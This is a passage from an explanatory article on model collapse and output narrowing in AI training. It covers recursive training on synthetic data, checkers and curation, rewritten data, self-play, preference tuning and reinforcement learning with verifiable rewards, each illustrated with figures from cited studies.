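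Each round of the experiments uses 128 examples. A fixed number are fresh, and the rest come from the previous model, sometimes with added random disturbances. A model counts as failing if, after six rounds, the most typical examples of a rare category (its "core") have fallen below half their original share.

Given the previous model's output, probability theory shows how likely each number of rare examples is in the next training set, but not how a neural network will respond to, say, three rare examples out of 128. To measure that response, the researchers trained many separate models for one round on sets with different numbers of rare examples, and recorded how often each model produced core examples. They combined these results with the probability of each count to forecast the risk after six rounds, and fixed the forecasts before running the full chains used to check them.

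For nine of ten types of generator, tested on points in a plane, the forecasts were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. The exception was the standard version of DDIM, a diffusion method, with an average error of 16.4 points. Its outputs contained more outliers in each generation, and by the sixth, outliers made up 47% of its samples on the rare side. Single rounds of training couldn't capture this gradual change. Shortening the sampling process reduced the outliers and cut the forecast error to 4.9 points.

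The table shows the results for clothing pictures when bags made up 20% of the real data. The last column is a simpler forecast that assumes each model copies the proportions in its training set.

| Fresh pictures out of 128 | Disturbances | Observed failures | Forecast | Forecast assuming exact copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
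| 112 | Yes | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

With 72 fresh pictures, the risk was about 9% without disturbances and 35% with them. Forecasts that assumed exact copying gave only about 40–60% of the observed risk, so the calculations for the hospital's tumour are probably optimistic. When bags were rarer, at 1.25–12.5% of the data, the risk without disturbances exceeded 20% in 15 of 16 settings, even though up to 76 of the 128 pictures were fresh.

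The method predicted the clothing results to within 4.0 points using 5,694 rounds of training, while an estimate based on full chains used 18,816 rounds and was off by 6.4 points. But developers have to repeat the measurements for each kind of disturbance. When the researchers reused responses measured without disturbances, they predicted a risk of 8.8%, while the observed risk was 35.4%.

The definition of failure also works less well for very rare categories. In the plane experiments with noise added to every synthetic point, the observed risk was about 26% when the rare category made up 5% of the data but only 2.5% when it made up 0.625%. The lower figure probably understates the risk, because the noise can move common points into the core region. When the category is very rare, a few of these points are enough to keep the core above half of its original share.

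## Can anything replace fresh human data?

A model needs an outside source of new information because of a mathematical rule called the data processing inequality, but that source doesn't have to be new human writing. Developers have tried other models' output, automatic checks, people's preferences, rewritten documents and games that a model plays against itself.

### What a model's output can contain

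Suppose a drug is equally likely to work against a tumour or not, so finding out which is true provides one bit of information. A hospital's archive holds one trial result. Such results are right 90% of the time, so this one provides 0.53 bits. A model trained on the archive writes reports about the trial but reverses the result in 10% of them, so a single report provides only 0.32 bits. Someone who read thousands of these reports could work out what the trial found, but would still have only 0.53 bits about the drug.

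The general rule applies to a chain in which the world W shapes the data D, only D influences the model M, and only M influences the output S. It states that

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D),

where I(W; S) is the average amount by which seeing S reduces uncertainty about W. The hospital can sample, reword and retrain as often as it likes, but it won't learn anything about patients that the archive and the model's earlier training data didn't already contain.

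The rule limits the total amount of information, regardless of how easy that information is to use. For example, the number 3,599 completely determines its prime factors, 59 and 61, so learning them adds no information. But finding the factors of a number with hundreds of digits can take an enormous amount of computing. A model can likewise combine facts from separate documents, or work out the consequences of a rule, and then learn from the results. Its training data already implied those results, but the model could not readily produce them before.

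The rule also stops applying when information enters from outside the chain. For example, another hospital's model may have learned from different patients, and a checker (a process outside the model that tests its outputs) may have access to facts the model lacks. A checker's yes-or-no answer adds at most one bit of information, and less when the answer is predictable. If only one output in 1,000 passes, the average answer adds about 0.011 bits.

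### Learning from other models

In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) tested whether models can pass on information from private data. They tuned two copies of a language model, one on science questions and the other on grade-school maths problems. Both copies also trained on the same books and, in some runs, on a shared pool of text that the two had written in response to prompts from their private data. The table shows the loss (lower is better) for a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 after 15 generations.

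| Model and task | Start | Real data only | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training data was synthetic, each model became much better at the other's task and hardly any worse at its own. The synthetic maths text gave the science model outside information because it came from problems that model had never seen. But the models' answers to science questions also became more alike, with similarity rising from 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical. With only real data, similarity fell slightly. As the models converge, each one's synthetic text contains less that is new to the other.

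Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether it is better to train one model on all the available data or several models on parts of it. They tuned 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model on separate parts of the same Wikipedia text. In each of ten rounds, they pooled everything the copies had written, shuffled it and divided it equally among the copies again.

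A single model did best at first, because it had the most real text to learn from, but over all ten rounds the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The group of 16 started badly but improved. With larger models of 350 million parameters, a group of 16 did best. When the researchers replaced 10% of the synthetic text with real text in each round, the single model benefited most, but the best group size hardly changed.

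Dividing the text into 16 parts doesn't add any information, so the data processing inequality still limits the group. The division may help because the models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. But each model trains on only a sixteenth as much synthetic text per round, so it has less opportunity to get worse. Hodel and West accept that this explains part of the benefit, though their further tests suggest it doesn't explain all of it. They used beam search in the main experiment and measured average perplexity rather than the survival of rare cases.

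Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, worked out which models in a network would collapse if retraining continued forever. By collapse, they mean that a model's error grows without limit compared with the error from training on the same amount of real data. They draw an arrow from each source of data to every model that learns from it. A source with no incoming arrows, which could be the real world or a model that has stopped training, is stable because it never changes. A model collapses if no path of arrows leads to it from a stable source, or if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that has no such path. The other models do not collapse.

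A clinic's model can therefore train only on the hospital's synthetic reports without collapsing, as long as the hospital's model trains on data from real patients. But a hospital's model trained on 99% real data eventually collapses if the other 1% comes from a model that trains only on its own output.

"Eventually" can mean thousands of generations here. In the earlier heart-width example, a model trained only on its own output gained squared error equal to 10% of the noise variance in each generation. A hospital that took 1% of its data from that model would pick up 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, of the model's squared error. The borrowed error would take about 10,000 generations to match the hospital's own sampling error. A frozen model also counts as stable under the theorem even if it never writes about the tumour, so the theorem shows where errors build up but not which rare cases are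 missing.

### How good does a checker have to be?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5 × 5 matrices. The network's single best guess was within 1% of the right answer for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices. But when the researchers used the network's own probabilities to choose among the 50, the chosen answer was that close for only 19.2%, so the network often produced a good answer that its probabilities failed to identify.

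Feng and colleagues then asked how accurate a checker must be. Let p be the share of synthetic answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. In a simplified problem with two possible answers and unlimited data, they prove that the next model becomes perfectly accurate if

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

If p is above this limit, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. p is below the limit exactly when p × ψ < (1 − p) × φ, meaning that most of the answers that pass the check are right. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are wrong, and the checker keeps 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so p is below the limit.

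An even less accurate checker was enough in the eigenvalue experiment, where the researchers trained new networks on up to 10 million synthetic answers. The new networks did worse than the one that produced the answers when nothing was checked, but a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. They began to beat the original when the checker kept every right answer and roughly half of the wrong ones, even though most of the answers in the training set were still wrong. This is probably because wrong numerical answers differ from one another and partly cancel out, whereas when only two answers are possible, the wrong ones all push training in the same direction.

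This condition doesn't keep the tumour in the training data. If a checker rejects every tumour report, right or wrong, the next model never learns about the tumour. But the checker's φ falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, because only one report in 1,000 is a tumour report and the checker still keeps nearly all the right reports.

Feng and colleagues also tested news summaries. They tuned a Llama 2 model on human summaries of an eighth of their training articles, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of the synthetic summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on this selection did better than one trained on all the human summaries. The selection still depended on human data, because the checker used the human summary of every article. Likewise, the perfect checker for eigenvalues used the right answers, which the researchers could have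 trained on directly. Checking reduces the need for real data only when it takes less work than collecting or working out the answers.

A model that is better at a task isn't always better at checking another model's work. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but when it chose among Llama 2's summaries, the results were about as good as random selection. Llama 2 did better when it chose from its own. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn, and note that the new articles also brought in outside information. However, that preference could remove unusual articles.

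### What happens when the checker is wrong

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated rounds of checking in a regression like the one for heart widths. The checker accepts a synthetic example if it is close enough to what the checker expects. Yi and colleagues prove that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to the centre of the checker's beliefs, regardless of the original data. A stricter checker makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

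This can make a biased checker look good for a while. Suppose the true average heart width is 120 mm, the model starts at 114 mm, and the checker is centred on 122 mm. If each round removes a fifth of the distance between the model and the checker, the model reaches 119.9 mm after six rounds, and its error has fallen from 6 mm to 0.1 mm. A hospital that stopped measuring then would think the method had worked. But after 20 rounds the model is at 121.9 mm, and its error is back up to 1.9 mm.

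Yi and colleagues also tried the method on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real pictures, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, a checker trained on 60,000 real pictures kept the most realistic 10% of the generated pictures of each digit. The gap between the statistics of real and generated pictures fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without the checker, the pictures got much worse. Checkers trained on fewer real pictures produced smaller gains, and weak ones made the generator worse. Even with the best checker, the gains levelled off, partly because it rejected a larger share of the kinds of picture that the generator produced poorly.

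The amount of checked data matters too. *Spend Wisely* (2025) studied language models that learn in rounds from selected solutions to maths problems. When the amount of data per round stayed constant, performance improved at first and then declined despite the selection. Performance generally kept rising when the amount grew from round to round, though it fell in some runs with very long training.

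### When preferences or local data decide what stays

People also select synthetic data without checking whether it is right. Many image generators offer four pictures per request, and the user enlarges a favourite. At least one public dataset, JourneyDB, contains the pictures that users enlarged. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled what happens when each new generator trains only on the favourites. They give every picture a score r and assume that a user picks it with probability proportional to e^r. They prove that the average score approaches the highest score available at the start, while the variation in scores shrinks to zero. If two kinds of picture tie for the highest score, both survive, but all lower-scoring pictures disappear.

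Even a weak preference compounds over repeated rounds. Suppose doctors choose between two synthetic reports at a time, and pick a tumour report over an ordinary one 45% of the time instead of 50%. Tumour reports' share then falls by a tenth in each round, from one report in 1,000 to about one in 8,200 after 20 rounds. If the doctors choose among four reports at a time, it falls to about one in 22,000. The loss comes from the doctors' preference rather than chance, so a larger dataset won't prevent it.

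Adding real reports in every round keeps the tumour's share from falling below a certain level. With a choice of two reports, the share would settle at about 53% of its original value if a tenth of each training set were real, and at about 91% if half were. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that a model trained with some real data in every round stays within a bounded distance of the real data, but doesn't return to it exactly.

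Preferences can change as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose preferences shift with the output they see. Selection then no longer has a fixed target and, according to the paper, preferences may drift while variety falls.

A checker whose data cover only part of the world can have a similar effect. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* proves that selecting data near one fixed target removes variety even when the old data stay in the collection. To test this with image generators, the researchers divided real pictures very unevenly among ten groups, as if each group were a hospital that saw different patients. In each of ten rounds, a filter compared generated pictures with a group's own skewed data and kept a quarter of them.

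The table shows recall, a measure of variety. Higher is better.

| Selection method | Small colour pictures | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Three filters using local data | 0.35–0.47 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Two filters combining information from all groups | 0.57–0.58 | 0.62–0.71 |

Every filter that used only local data did worse than random selection on the small colour pictures, but better on faces. The researchers think this is because faces have so much in common that even a skewed collection is a useful guide. The best filters combined summaries of every group's data without sharing the original pictures. This could be a practical way for hospitals to recognise a tumour report that one of them would otherwise mistake for an error.

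### Rewriting real documents

Developers can also have a model rewrite real documents instead of writing freely. A rewritten article can't contain more facts than the original and the model's earlier training data provide. But each rewrite starts from a real document, so errors needn't build up over generations. Training on several versions of the same article can also help a model learn a fact instead of one wording of it.

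Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tested rewritten text as training data for its technical report on the Kimi K2 model (2025). It trained an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways and then asked it short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes through the original text, 27.4% after ten passes through one rewritten version, and 28.9% after a single pass through ten different rewritten versions. Moonshot also compared the rewritten passages with the originals to check that the meaning was unchanged.

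*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rewritten web pages with textbook-style material that models generated from scratch. With large datasets, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten pages alone gave no such advantage. Generated textbooks alone led to clearly higher losses on many kinds of text, especially with small datasets.

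These results suggest that rewriting can get more out of existing human text, but they cover only one round of synthetic data and are mostly average scores. A rewriter might still drop an odd detail that seemed unimportant, such as the one sentence in an X-ray report that mentions a small nodule. A comparison of overall meaning could easily miss the omission.

### Learning from games and documents

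AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without any human games. It started with the rules, played against itself and learned from the results. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost 6. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the rules already determine which moves win. AlphaZero used computation to find good moves, and the rules settled the result of every game without error.

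Language is harder because it has no complete set of rules. A model can write questions for itself, but if it also writes the answers, it may train on its own mistakes. It also can't ask about facts it has never learned. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025) tries to solve both problems by basing the questions on documents. One model plays two roles. The Challenger reads a passage and writes a question that the passage answers. The Reasoner has to answer without seeing the passage. An automatic check then compares the Reasoner's answer with the one from the passage.

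The Challenger's reward depends on how many of the Reasoner's eight attempts at a question are correct. The reward is highest, at 1, when half are correct. It falls to 0.37 when only one is correct, and to 0.04 when all or none are. As the Reasoner improves, the Challenger has to find harder questions to keep earning the full reward.

Liu and colleagues trained four models this way, using 20,000 documents. The table shows their average percentage scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

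| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion parameters | 14.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion parameters | 20.5 | 32.4 |

All four models did better than with R-Zero, a similar method in which the model makes up its own questions without documents. Both roles also improved. Later versions of the Challenger reduced a fixed Reasoner's success rate from 55% to 35%, while later versions of the Reasoner raised their success rate against a fixed Challenger from 55% to 85%. Without the documents, Liu and colleagues' method produced only limited improvement.

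SPICE reduces the need for people to write questions and answers, but it still depends on documents that came mostly from the web. It checks the Reasoner's answers only against what the Challenger took from a passage, so if the passage is wrong or the Challenger misreads it, the Reasoner is rewarded for repeating the mistake. The Challenger also gets almost no reward for questions that the Reasoner never answers correctly, so training does little to keep it producing questions about a rare fact that the Reasoner has never learned.

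### New knowledge from proofs

Mathematics provides the best evidence that new knowledge doesn't have to come from new human data. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the field's most famous open problems. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026).

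This example is less clear-cut because credit for it is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, a new human idea played a part. But in November OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) describes the result in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!". The proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules.

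These systems show that a model can go well beyond what people have written if it can search for long enough and a reliable checker can confirm the result. They learned from a great deal of human mathematics, though, so they don't show that a model could do without human data. A checked proof is useful training data, however unusual it is. Lean accepts a valid proof even if its method is new, so it doesn't have the bias toward familiar cases that a filter trained on examples can have.

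Computation can replace new data when the answer is already implicit in what the model has, as a theorem is implicit in its axioms. But someone or something has to observe facts about a particular place or time, such as how common a tumour is. If a new industrial chemical made the tumour ten times as common last year, a hospital can't work that out by reasoning from its archive.

### When there is no cheap checker

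Much useful work lies between these extremes. Pure logic isn't enough to produce a good business plan, history book or treatment decision, and nobody can check one in a few seconds. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly.

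We would expect a gap like this from the experiments on checkers. If a computer can quickly test millions of answers, a model can learn from the few that pass, but it gets far fewer corrections when each test takes a month or needs an expert. Fast automatic checks also don't cover every part of a task. A program may compile and still do the wrong thing, as Song and colleagues found with models that trained on their own code.

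Skills from checkable tasks might carry over to open-ended ones. SPICE raised scores on general reasoning tests by about as much as on mathematics, even though its checker only compared short answers. But the reasoning tests also have definite right answers, so they don't measure whether the model got better at tasks like writing a history book. Developers can also ask people or other models to judge open-ended work. This may help for a while, but Yi and colleagues' result suggests that repeated training would pull a model toward the judges' views, including their mistakes.

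The hospital could ask a radiologist to review synthetic reports, which takes less time than writing them, and to reject any that describe an impossible tumour. But a synthetic report can be plausible, and reading it won't reveal how often the tumour it describes occurs or what it looks like at an early stage in patients nobody has examined. To find that out, the hospital has to scan more patients and confirm the diagnoses, for example with biopsies. It could use its model to decide which patients to examine first, but the results would still be fresh data.

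## Do models narrow even when they learn from people?

Even without recursive training, developers can narrow a model by tuning it toward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. Both kinds of tuning can make the model give common answers more often and rare ones less often.

### How a reward sharpens the output

Preference tuning starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers usually train it on example answers first, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then show people pairs of answers to the same request and record which answer each person prefers. In the classic method, a second model learns to predict these choices and gives each answer y a score, or reward, r(y). Developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

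Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the standard form of this objective. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer, and π(y) the probability after tuning. Training maximises the average, over the tuned model's answers, of

r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

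At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value, c, for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − c)/β), so

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a base model, asked for a metaphor about time, compares it to a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 10%. The rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the three probabilities by e² (7.39), e¹ (2.72) and e⁰ (1), which gives 4.43, 0.82 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 5.35, gives new probabilities of 83%, 15% and 2%. The table shows the results for other rewards and penalties.

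| Rewards (river, thief, weaver) | β | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 93% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 28% | 38% | 34% |

The formula narrows the output when the reward favours answers that were already common, or when β is so small that a slight difference in reward determines the answer. Equal rewards change nothing, and a reward for unusual answers can make the three answers more equally likely.

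### Why raters favour familiar answers

Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for familiar text typicality bias. They model it by adding α × ln π₀(y) to the reward, so that an answer earns more if the base model finds it more probable. In the formula for the optimum, this raises the base probability to the power

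γ = 1 + α/β.

If the three metaphors are equally good and α equals β, then γ is 2. Squaring the base probabilities gives a ratio of 36 to 9 to 1, so the probability of the river metaphor rises to 78% and that of the weaver falls to 2%. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect, but here training has changed the model itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same rating for correctness, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07. Some of this preference may be deserved, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimates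 also can't simply be put into the formula for γ, because the researchers measured log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

Typicality bias isn't the only cause of narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. More than two thirds of the fall therefore came before the model was trained on preferences between answers.

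### How similar are chatbots' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked chatbots. Each model answered every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured their similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

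These scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that gave different ideas, such as a river and a thief, in response to the same request. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains unexplained.

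Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of these answers, and in 90.2% of the answers they re-examined from the original study. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea and many less common ones. Weavers appeared in only 13.6% of the new answers.

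People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be copying human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected chatbots had written most of them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that answers from different model families were more alike than human answers in almost every language. The eight exceptions all involved very small models whose non-English output was incoherent, which made it look more varied.

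*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 279 requests using 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, structure and style, rather than relying on embeddings alone. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence.

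Qiu and colleagues then compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open models. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Differences between models, however, grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. The distance between models rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching but fell by 10% when measured by embeddings. The biggest increase was in how models end their answers. Someone who wants variety may therefore gain more from asking another model than from asking the same one again. However, the researchers mostly tested small models and note that larger commercial ones may behave differently.

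### Can practice on checkable problems narrow a model?

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a model typically attempts each problem several times. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The rewards don't depend on human taste, and the checker adds outside information. But the model can only be rewarded for solutions it produces. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that eight attempts include a correct one is about 8%.

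A single-attempt score can hide what happens to such problems. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. But the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model almost never solves the second problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search are most useful on problems that a model solves only occasionally.

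Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. Tuned models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its tuned version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

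Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Because more attempts allow more lucky guesses, they also read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They have weaker evidence that the tuned models' reasoning was already present in the base models, because they used only two problems to measure the probability the base model assigned to that reasoning.

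Another objection is that training was too short. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites a claim that prolonged training expands the range of solvable problems and keeps the tuned model ahead. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested a model from that work, called ProRL, along with three others. Each model had 128 attempts at 1,060 competition problems. The table shows the tuned model's lead over its base in percentage points.

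| Tuned model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion parameters) | 7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL (1.5 billion) | 11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason (7 billion) | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 3.7 | −0.1 |

The two smaller models had statistically significant losses, but neither larger model showed a clear loss. Yang also re-examined nine public models under the shorter length limits common in earlier work. Only one passed the test for a real reversal, and only narrowly. It failed after a correction for testing nine models. Length limits can distort the comparison because an attempt that runs out of space counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for its tuned version. The reversal is therefore real in some models, but smaller and less general than it appeared in the first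 graphs.

Training made most hard problems easier. The losses at high numbers of attempts came from the 2–3% of previously solvable problems that the tuned models never solved. On these, the models usually gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. For example, ProRL's base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

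*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes diversity collapse to too much practice on problems the model can already solve. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, single-attempt success on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

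After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the new ones, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of 256 straight failures. The losses were avoidable. When Chen and colleagues concentrated training on problems the model seldom solved, its success rate on a test of olympiad problems rose from 28.5% to 37.1% with one attempt and stayed at 78.5% with 256 attempts. A standard method reduced the rate with 256 attempts to 68.7%.

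Training too much on hard problems can also make a model forget what it could already do. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with handwritten digits in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They first trained a network on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then rewarded it for correct classifications. Using mostly common digits in the second stage, or all digits equally, reduced the share of pictures the network could classify correctly within several attempts. Using mostly rare digits increased this share at first, but then the network began to forget the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues think this helps explain the conflicting results. In their view, a weak base model shows clear gains from hard problems because it has little to forget, while forgetting can outweigh those gains in a strong one.

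### Is the variety hidden or lost?

In theory, preference tuning never removes an answer completely, because it multiplies each answer's base probability by a positive number. If typicality bias had squared the probabilities of the three metaphors, sampling whole answers at a temperature of 2 would restore the original 60%, 30% and 10%. Real models apply temperature to one token at a time, so a high setting also introduces mistakes. In practice, variety is only hidden, not lost, if a different prompt or sampling method can bring it back with reasonable effort.

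Zhang and colleagues tried to recover hidden variety by asking for five jokes with the probability of each, instead of one joke. They call this method verbalized sampling. For Tulu's poems, it raised the variety score after preference tuning from 10.8% to about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters gave pairs of jokes 1.83 with ordinary prompts and 3.01 with the new method. But just asking for five jokes scored 2.93, so the stated probabilities added little there. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found the method no better overall than asking a model for all the answers it could think of.

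A higher variety score doesn't always mean more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the embeddings of the answers became more varied. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled.

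Some of the narrowing from RLVR is harder to reverse. Yue and colleagues raised a tuned model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The tuned model then did slightly better with many attempts, but still worse than the base model. Yang gave tuned models up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to problems they no longer solved, and the models still failed on most of these problems. In another experiment, four models trained with RLVR fell behind their shared base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. The missing solutions may not have a probability of zero, but that makes little difference to someone who can't make thousands more attempts.

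Hidden variety can also be lost if developers train the next model on outputs from ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each, then tuned three smaller models on the questions and worked solutions. The smaller models' average accuracy fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the questions came from ordinary prompts. It rose to 34.3% when the prompt asked for five questions at a time, and to 36.1% when the prompt also asked for their probabilities.

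### When is narrowing useful?

Many questions, such as what the capital of France is, have one right answer, so variety in a chatbot's answers to them isn't useful. Jiang and colleagues sorted real requests to GPT-4 and found that about a quarter of those seeking information or content had a single valid answer. Sharpening helps with these if the right answer is already the most likely one. For example, if there is one wrong alternative, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% raises a right answer from 60% to 69%. But if the wrong answer starts at 60%, it rises to 69% instead, unless the reward favours the right answer strongly enough to reverse this.

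A model can also give the same answer every time without failing on rare cases. A hospital's model could give each patient one consistent diagnosis and still recognise the tumour whenever it appears. A doctor wants that single answer for a clear fracture, but when a faint shadow could be several things, the doctor needs a list of possibilities that includes the tumour, even if it is the least likely.

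## What happens when the world changes and the model does not?

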